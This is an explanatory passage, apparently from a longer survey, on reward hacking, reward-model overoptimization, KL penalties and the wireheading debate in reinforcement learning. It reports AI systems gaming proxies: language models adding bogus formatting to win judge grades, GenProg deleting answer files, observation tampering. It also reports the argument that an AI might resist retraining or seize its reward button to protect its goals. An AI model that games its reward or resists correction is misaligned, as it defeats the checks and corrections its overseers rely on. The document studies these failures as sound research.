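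Skalse and colleagues prove in their first theorem that only the trivial kinds of proxy are unhackable if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that one can change the action probabilities a little in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, as do the set of all nearly deterministic policies and the set of all policies whose score comes within some fixed amount of the best. The theorem therefore still applies when designers consider only well-trained agents.

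The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights and later steps counting for less. Unless the true and proxy rewards rank all policies in the same order, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. In the example, suppose the probability of waiting falls by ten percentage points, with three going to merging promptly and seven to never merging. The true reward changes by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, while the proxy reward rises by 0.03. The same shift has the same effect on any policy that waits at least 10% of the time.

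Unhackability is easier to achieve when the set of policies is finite. According to the second theorem, for any true reward and any finite set of policies there is a nontrivial unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this needs one more condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. The three merge policies meet this condition. If we replace waiting with a coin toss between the other two options, they no longer do, and any proxy will rank the three in the true order, in the reverse order, or all equal.

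A useful proxy may exist on a finite set of policies and still be easy to miss. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms that its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Neither theorem describes a small neural network exactly. Its weights can vary continuously, so it can represent infinitely many policies, but with few weights these are only a small part of all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy may or may not be hackable on such a limited set. In the merge example, the proxy is unhackable on the set containing prompt merging and every mixture of waiting and never merging, but hackable on the set containing waiting and every mixture of prompt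 merging and never merging. Restricting a network can therefore make a flawed proxy safe, but only if the restriction happens to exclude the policies that would make the proxy hackable.

The theorems also do not predict whether training will reach the harmful policies. Skalse and colleagues do warn that an agent may learn simple behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true reward early on, leading its designers to trust the proxy. The small networks on the merge road learned behaviour of this kind. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies, control how hard they optimize, or give up on optimizing rewards. Marklund and colleagues later made limited capability part of a theorem on catastrophe.

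### How far the result reaches

The networks were very small. The trusted policy for the merge task with the speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units, and the largest trusted network in any task had two layers of 96. Size may not have the same effect in a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text before reward training begins.

Pan and colleagues also designed their proxies to be wrong, so their failure rate of five in nine doesn't estimate how often a proxy fails when an engineer has tried to get it right. The experiment shows that greater capability under a fixed proxy can turn an acceptable policy into a bad one, and that the change can be abrupt.

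Laidlaw and colleagues later confirmed that the exploits are real by training agents on three of these tasks, with five random seeds each. They compared an agent trained on the proxy, an agent trained on the true reward, and a base policy that represents reasonable ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
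|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

If we treat the proxy-trained agent as the full optimizer, the base policy in the traffic task has a safety margin of about 55,000. Training on the true reward would have gained only about 1,350 over the base policy, so the harm avoided by not optimizing the proxy was about 40 times the benefit of optimizing the true reward. In the pandemic task, the ratio was less than two because ordinary policy left much more room for improvement.

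Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition used by Skalse and colleagues far too strict because almost no realistic proxy passes it. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and they count it as reward hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. All three proxies in the table are hackable by that standard. But a base policy that imitates ordinary drivers is not a weak optimizer of average speed, so these results do not test whether a smaller network is safer than a larger one.

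More recent papers use the tasks to test remedies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct flawed proxies with human preferences between pairs of runs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses versions of the traffic and pandemic tasks. The evidence for the finding about network size still comes mainly from the original experiment. The pattern did not appear in the nearest recent comparison, the text gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao, where the larger trained model did about as well as the smaller one on hidden reward, or better.

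Size was only a rough stand-in for capability, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, since a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026), for example, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the policy as a Python program. It was given a description of the states and actions and the code of the reward function. In each round it wrote ten candidate programs, then revised its approach based on how the best one performed. On the traffic and glucose tasks, these programs scored higher than neural networks trained by a standard reinforcement learning method within the study's training budget. On the pandemic task, the language model approach needed less than a sixtieth as much interaction with the simulator as the standard method.

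The winning programs were sets of simple rules, so the policy was small and the capability lay in the model that wrote it. Limiting the policy's size would have done little to restrain this kind of optimizer. The model also had access to the reward formula, so it might be able to infer, without trial and error, that a parked car raises the average speed. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill did not compare proxy reward with true reward, so their results do not show whether the programs that beat the networks also exploited the proxies.

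## Language models trained against a learned reward model

The networks on the merge road started with no skills and learned everything from the proxy. A chatbot first learns to write from an enormous amount of human text, and developers then train it to give the answers people prefer. People can't judge every answer during this training, so the proxy objective is a score from a *reward model*, a second neural network that scores answers to prompts.

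Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, much like the predictor that the simulated robot hand exploited. Usually, if answer A scores x points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a one-point lead means 73% and a two-point lead means 88%. Most comparisons involve ordinary answers, but optimization favors answers with extremely high scores, where the reward model may be badly wrong.

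### A gold model in place of people

Researchers need fresh human judgements at every stage of optimization to see when answers start getting worse, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Then they optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

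They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, they use the proxy scores to gradually update the language model's weights.

For best-of-n, one can calculate the KL divergence from the base policy without running anything. Take an answer that outscores a fraction u of the base policy's answers. It wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws, so best-of-n makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among winning answers. Since log u averages −1/n among winners,

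KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The rise and fall of the true score

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, then

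best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves early on, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and on the method. (The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, at twice the distance and four times the divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gain of β·e^(α/β − 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

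Suppose, only for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n peak is then at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 nats. For large n the divergence is close to log n − 1, so reaching the peak takes about e⁵, or 148, answers.

| Answers sampled, n | d | KL in nats | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
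| about 24 million | 4 | 16 | 0 |

Under the formula, the gain peaks at 148 sampled answers and falls to zero at 24 million. Beyond that, losses grow without limit, so a system that stops at the peak has a very large safety margin, at least in theory. Stopping too soon also gives up some of the possible gain, a quarter of it for a system that picks from six answers. But the gain is at least three-quarters of the maximum anywhere between six and 22,000 answers, so a developer could misjudge the stopping point badly and still keep most of it.

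The decline was also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. In the example, measuring the true gain at d = 0.5 and d = 1 would be enough to calculate both constants and find the peak, and neither measurement takes more than about six answers per prompt. Real measurements are noisy, so a developer would want more of them. A developer who can measure the true score would get far more warning than the sudden transitions in the traffic simulations gave, but the proxy score alone would give none, because it keeps rising past the peak.

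A limit in nats set for one method does not apply to the other. With the same constants, reinforcement learning would peak at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also required far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays near the base policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, and some of the accumulated change affects neither score.

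Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may reward length itself, and optimization will produce answers much longer than anyone wants.

### Larger judges and larger policies

Enlarging the reward model had a different effect from enlarging the policy. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline began after more optimization. In the example, halving β to 0.125 moves the best-of-n peak from 148 answers to 24 million. At 24 million answers, the whole gain from using the reward model with the larger β is gone. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing.

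Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize sooner than one with 1.2 billion, although they had expected it to. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against a simple claim that more capable models lose the safety margin sooner.

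One possible reason for the difference from the control tasks is that even the smaller language model can already produce most of the answers that the larger one can. On the merge road, larger networks found a policy that the small ones never found during training. But a comparison of only two policy sizes is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues did not think either model could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

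Smaller models sometimes do worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The trained model contains an implicit reward model, because one can score an answer by how much more likely training made it. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as they allowed more KL divergence, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, most runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data.

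The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and under one method hardly overoptimized at all. The smaller models also relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit scores. Tight limits on divergence had a similar effect at every size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or a tight limit on divergence, relies on simple features. If so, incomplete optimization can change what a system optimizes as well as how far it gets, and the cruder objective may be more harmful. But in these methods the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so the larger models may have done better only because they were better reward models.

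The best recent evidence for the erosion claim comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. They used language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. One kind of judge reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the two smallest policies were still near their best at about step 460, where the record ended. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

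The largest policy declined first, although its peak was also the highest. A developer could get the best stories from it by stopping early, but a stopping point that suited a smaller model would come too late. When judges gave only a verdict, larger policies wrote better-rated stories throughout. Raychev and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also measured the decline against training steps, not KL divergence, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier one. Their gold-standard judge was also fallible, agreeing with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.

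In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models against judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning first. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from their own judge, and all of them ended in severe reward hacking by the gold judge's standard. Larger judges raised the peak score from the gold judge and delayed the hacking, but didn't prevent it. Some policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the gold judge, but they did so by exploiting its weaknesses.

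That result shows a limit of every experiment with a gold model. If the policy learns to exploit the gold model too, the proxy and gold scores rise together and nothing looks wrong. Gao and colleagues say that their design leaves out the gap between gold labels and what people want, citing the robot hand as an example.

### Penalties in practice

Developers often subtract a penalty from a policy's reward to discourage it from moving too far from the base policy. Training then maximizes the policy's average proxy score minus λ times its KL divergence from the base policy, where a larger λ means a tighter limit. Because developers choose this limit deliberately, one might hope it gives a better safety margin than an accidental failure to optimize fully.

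In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at each level of divergence but left the true (gold) score the same, so it worked like stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking.

Other experiments found a clear benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small language models on school mathematics problems. A simple rule checked the final answer in some runs, while in others a second language model received the correct answer and graded the work from 1 to 5. These are the test results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

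| Source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the model trained against the judge lost nearly all its ability to answer correctly. Policies learned to add surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, which raised the judge's grades. If the unpenalized run is treated as a full optimizer, the penalty gave a safety margin of almost 54 percentage points. It gave no margin with the rule-based reward, which left much less to exploit. For a smaller model, the penalty raised accuracy by only 3.5 points with the judge and lowered it by about 8 points with the rule. Some developers have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards.

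The penalty also helped in a test with an ordinary reward model. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers, against 44.2% without any penalty. Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, so in this test the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone.

The method in the last column of the table limits the gradient instead, which measures how steeply the expected proxy score would rise if training adjusted the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often lie on narrow, steep peaks of the proxy score, so they penalize steepness without limiting how far the policy moves. In the runs with a judge, the gradient grew just as hacking began, so it could warn developers who cannot measure the true score. But a hack on a broad, flat part of the proxy would not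 produce this signal, and Ackermann and colleagues say that watching the gradient could then mislead developers.

A limit can also be too tight. When Raychev and colleagues varied a similar restraint in their story-writing experiment, the weakest setting reached a gold rating of 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest, on a scale derived from head-to-head comparisons. In that range, the strong restraint limited improvement without preventing any visible harm.

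### How much optimization the data can support

A developer who limits divergence must still decide how much to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate that limit to the amount of data used to train the reward model. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats.

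They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of N random draws from a normal distribution beats the average by about σ√(2 log N) when N is large. A budget of K nats lets a policy do roughly as well as choosing the best of eᴷ answers, which gives the first limit. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about any others. Even unlimited optimization can therefore do no better than pick the best of those relevant answers.

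Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

| Relevant comparisons, pM | Suggested budget, log(pM) | Highest possible gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 5.3σ |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.6 nats | 7.4σ |

The budget doubles with each row, which requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons because log(x²) = 2 log x. The first doubling takes a thousand times as much data and the second takes a million times as much, but each raises the highest possible gain by only 41%. If a developer only doubles the data each time the optimization doubles, the optimization soon goes far beyond what the data can support.

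To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The diminishing returns are therefore clear, but their exact form is less certain.

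Unlike the earlier curves, this bound does not fall; it goes flat once K passes log(1 + 2pM). Because it is a ceiling on what any policy can achieve, a real policy may still drop below it, and Aouad and colleagues expect that too much optimization of an imperfect proxy will eventually lower the true reward. But their proof constructs a proxy that avoids this decline by giving each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. The average proxy score then always equals the average true score, so optimizing harder never makes answers worse on average, and stopping short of full optimization provides no safety margin. The true reward can decline only if the reward model overrates some answers relative to what its data justify.

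The squaring rule assumes researchers choose the comparisons in advance. Developers can also pause during training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the true gain. With the illustrative constants, two rounds would add about 3.5 to a peak gain of 5. They did not test this, and they assumed α and β stay the same in every round.

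### When a small divergence allows a large error

A cap on KL divergence is weak protection against rare disasters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the cap can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Extreme errors are then still rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution.

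Suppose the chance that the base policy produces an answer with an error above t is 1/t³. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t and leaves everything else in proportion. Each such answer adds more than t points to the proxy score, so the average score rises by about 10 points or more, whatever t is. The last column shows the divergence if the errors were instead light-tailed, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t.

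| Error threshold, t | Share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there is a policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. A limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't limit the proxy score. Nearly all of the new policy's answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% of answers avoids this particular problem, because it makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before.

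"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because the policy in the theorem ends up no better than the base policy. It would do real harm only if its high-error answers were actively bad and common enough to matter. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward would rule them out, though a cap can cause problems when the true stakes vary widely, as in share trading.

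Kwa and colleagues prove that the result reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward of the best policy then grows without limit, provided true quality has no upper bound. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, in which failing to fully optimize the objective gives no protection.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The smaller one looked light-tailed on random strings of text. The larger one looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but its results on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger one scored abnormally high. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find strings with even higher scores, but a KL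 budget seems to protect against rare, extreme errors with this model.

Kwa and colleagues think the gold score fell because the errors in those experiments depended on true quality. They give an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong selection returns middling answers. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only their size would miss the problem.

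### Errors that do no harm

Some errors help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied *policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, which make an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's current average. In their simplest case, the push towards an answer y is

(probability of y) × (score of y − average score).

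Training strongly pushes the policy towards an answer that is already common, even if that answer is only fairly good. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so the average reward is −0.62. The push towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer is rarer than at the start, and training almost stops.

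If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, the average falls to −0.98, the push towards the best answer is 0.020, and the mediocre answer gets a slight push down. The policy then moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. Their proof assumes a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients, although they saw similar delays in simulations with sampled gradients.

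Other errors make little difference. If the proxy scores an answer wrongly but still below the starting average, training generally makes that answer less likely anyway. Errors on answers that the base policy almost never gives are also harmless for a while. The proof covers longer training only if those answers start out rarer, and the initial probability it requires falls exponentially with training time. Many of a reward model's worst errors may be on such rare answers, so a short run can be safe from errors that would affect a much longer one.

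The same mechanism can make the safety margin negative, so that weak optimization does more harm than full optimization. Suppose a common answer is bad by the true objective but gets a middling proxy score, while the best answer gets the highest score. A full optimizer would choose the best answer, but policy gradient training may stall on the bad one for a long time.

Shang and colleagues saw this kind of stalling in a real language model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, either scheme tended to work.

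If errors differ this much in their effects, the number of errors a reward model makes is a poor guide to how safely one can optimize it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the improvement in true reward. Even after they stopped counting errors that were probably harmless, the correlation stayed below 0.4. Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single training run, where training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better story writer than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

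## Reward the agent never learns to seek: the wireheading dispute

A system can earn a high score through a learned habit, such as the CoastRunners boat's circling of its lagoon, without aiming at the score. The difference between earning reward and aiming at it matters most for wireheading, in which a system tampers with its reward signal to get the maximum reward instead of doing its task. A cleaning robot that could edit the file recording its reward might enter the largest number the file can hold and never clean again. A full optimizer of recorded reward would do this at the first opportunity. If training normally produces systems that don't seek reward, they will fall far short of that maximum, and the shortfall might protect people however capable the systems become.

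### Turner's argument

AI alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the best-known case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward probably won't become a trained agent's main goal, even if the agent is very intelligent. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He later limited the argument to policy gradient methods.

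The argument starts from the role of reward in training, where it is a number the algorithm uses to adjust the network's weights. The adjustment strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the button press strengthens habits that involve those things. It doesn't automatically create thoughts about the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent must want.

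Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Pressing would strengthen its tendency to press buttons. A robot whose habits all concern rubbish has a reason to avoid that, because a robot that spends its days pressing a button leaves the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent a similar reason. He gives the same explanation for why people usually don't wirehead, which is that they care about things such as their dogs and wireheading would make them stop caring.

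An agent may also fail to discover wireheading because it never tries it. Policy gradient training can directly strengthen only actions the agent has taken, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce a long sequence of exactly the right commands.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so developers will not build one that explores that way.

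Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If every training level rewards the agent for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training equally favours agents that like red objects and agents that like reward.

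Turner allows some exceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximizing reward with unlimited computing power, would wirehead. An ordinary agent could also come to care about reward if it thinks about reward while earning it, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. Training on many different tasks may encourage this, since thinking about reward can help with all of them, while a habit of looking for bins helps with only one. Turner had not tried to analyse language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. The essay's argument would matter most for today's leading models, but it is also least secure for them, because they learn from text first and then train on many kinds of task.

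### Graders that make small mistakes

Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from human preferences, disagreed in the comments under Turner's 2022 essay. He argued that if an agent understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore one of trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

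Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, distinguished rare, large mismatches between reward and the task from frequent, small ones. If maximizing reward differs from doing the task only when the agent seizes control of its reward, the agent may never experience the difference. But if people rate its answers, the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest, so nearly every training episode slightly favors thinking about reward.

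A small advantage can add up over many training steps. Suppose an agent has a habit of seeking reward and a habit of completing tasks, and the odds that it uses the reward-seeking one start at 1 to 1,000. If each training step raises those odds by 0.1%, they become even after about 6,900 steps. If a better grader cuts the increase to 0.01% per step, they become even after about 69,000. On this model, a better grader delays the loss of protection but doesn't prevent it.

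Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might learn, replied that other things may not be equal. For instance, regularization, a set of techniques that push a network towards simpler or smaller weights, could favour the task-completing habit even if that habit scored slightly lower. The odds might then never shift. The dispute depends on which of these two effects is larger, and neither side measured them.

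### Errors that might cancel

Turner returned to the subject in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which criticizes a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that such systems tend towards wireheading as they become more intelligent. Turner called this "nonsense", though his post excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about very long training on rich tasks with rewards for outcomes, Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency.

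Other readers pointed to systems that search for reward directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a trained network with a tree search of possible moves. One commenter in the same discussion argued that with enough search, the program would evaluate every line of play by its true final result, so errors in the network would not affect its choice of moves. Turner answered that AlphaZero plays extremely well without the search, so most of its skill comes from learned judgement. He would call a planning agent reward-driven if most of its optimization came from the search. But developers can increase the amount of search after training by using more computing power. An agent that plans can also work out how to tamper with its reward without ever having tried it, so the low odds of finding the right commands by chance would not prevent tampering.

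Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, raised a more general objection in a comment on the 2024 post. Designers intend reinforcement learning algorithms to maximize reward, so if the reward is flawed, an algorithm that worked perfectly could produce a dangerous system. Real algorithms deviate from that ideal in ways that researchers only partly understand, and Kosoy saw no reason to expect these deviations to make the system safe while leaving it highly capable.

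Byrnes partly agreed. He thought a flaw in the reward and a flaw in the learning could cancel out in particular cases, such as wireheading, but that nobody should assume they will. Suppose a long sequence of actions would let an AI hack its own memory and receive maximal reward, but random exploration never produces that sequence. Later the AI becomes able to foresee what the sequence would do, and avoids it because it would change what the AI cares about. Since the AI never performs the sequence, training never reinforces it, so the AI scores lower than it could and people are better off.

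| What the example requires | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Exploration does not reach the tampering first | Tampering takes only a step or two |
| The AI already cares about something other than reward | Grader mistakes have taught it to seek reward |
| The AI understands what tampering would do to its goals | It tampers before it can foresee the effect |
| The AI acts to protect its current goals | It follows habits without considering its future self |

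The first requirement fails in several cases that researchers have observed. GenProg deleted the file of correct answers through blind search, and an agent in the Tomato Watering gridworld can tamper with its own observations by stepping on a tile. The third requirement is partly under the developers' control. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. Developers who do that have imposed a limit, so they are not relying on luck alone.

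Kosoy also replied that reinforcement learning does not search at random, and that learning algorithms tend to favour simple explanations of their training data. "Reward is whatever appears in this part of the input" is a simple goal, while human preferences are very complex. If both fit the data, the algorithm's bias towards simplicity may make wireheading more likely. Kosoy further argued that ruling out wireheading would only replace it with another failure, perhaps an equally bad one. In the same way, a faulty navigation system does not make a rocket bound for the moon likely to land on Mars.

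Invented numbers help test the second reply. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of becoming a wireheader, a 45% chance of acquiring some other harmful goal, and a 5% chance of acquiring the intended one. If an argument rules out wireheading but gives no other information, both remaining chances double, to 90% for another harmful goal and 10% for the intended one. Kosoy is right that the argument does not select for the good outcome. Whether it provides a safety margin depends on how much harm a wireheader would do compared with whatever replaces it, and neither Kosoy nor Byrnes had evidence about that.

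The protective step in the example works equally well for any goal. An AI that wants to clear rubbish would refuse to wirehead, and so would one that wants to hoard it. Either might resist retraining for the same reason. Turner's essay quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, if only to stop others from using it to change the AI's values. Developers would then have avoided wireheading but would still have a system that opposes their corrections.

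Byrnes and Kosoy also disagreed about how much human behavior shows about AI. Byrnes observed that many people avoid cocaine even though they expect to enjoy it, and thought he could explain this with a reinforcement learning model of the brain. Kosoy suspected that the brain is a different kind of learner, one that can reason about its own learning and recognize a drug as a trap. If so, the example is evidence only about AI systems built in a similar way. Byrnes concluded only that a plan for making AI safe could reasonably include this kind of argument as one part, and he did not offer such a plan.

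### A coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment demonstrates Turner's point that training rewards whatever accompanies reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received reward only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

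This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognize pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

As Turner would predict, the CoinRun agent did not learn to seek reward, but this gave no protection. The reward was correct in this game, because the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin. If a coin is worth 10, a full optimizer scores 10 on both the proxy and the true objective, while an agent that runs past the coin scores 0 on both. The agent's shortfall of 10 on the proxy therefore comes with a loss of 10 on the true objective, which is a safety margin of −10. A learned heuristic can provide a margin only if the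 reward is flawed and the heuristic happens to be better than the reward.

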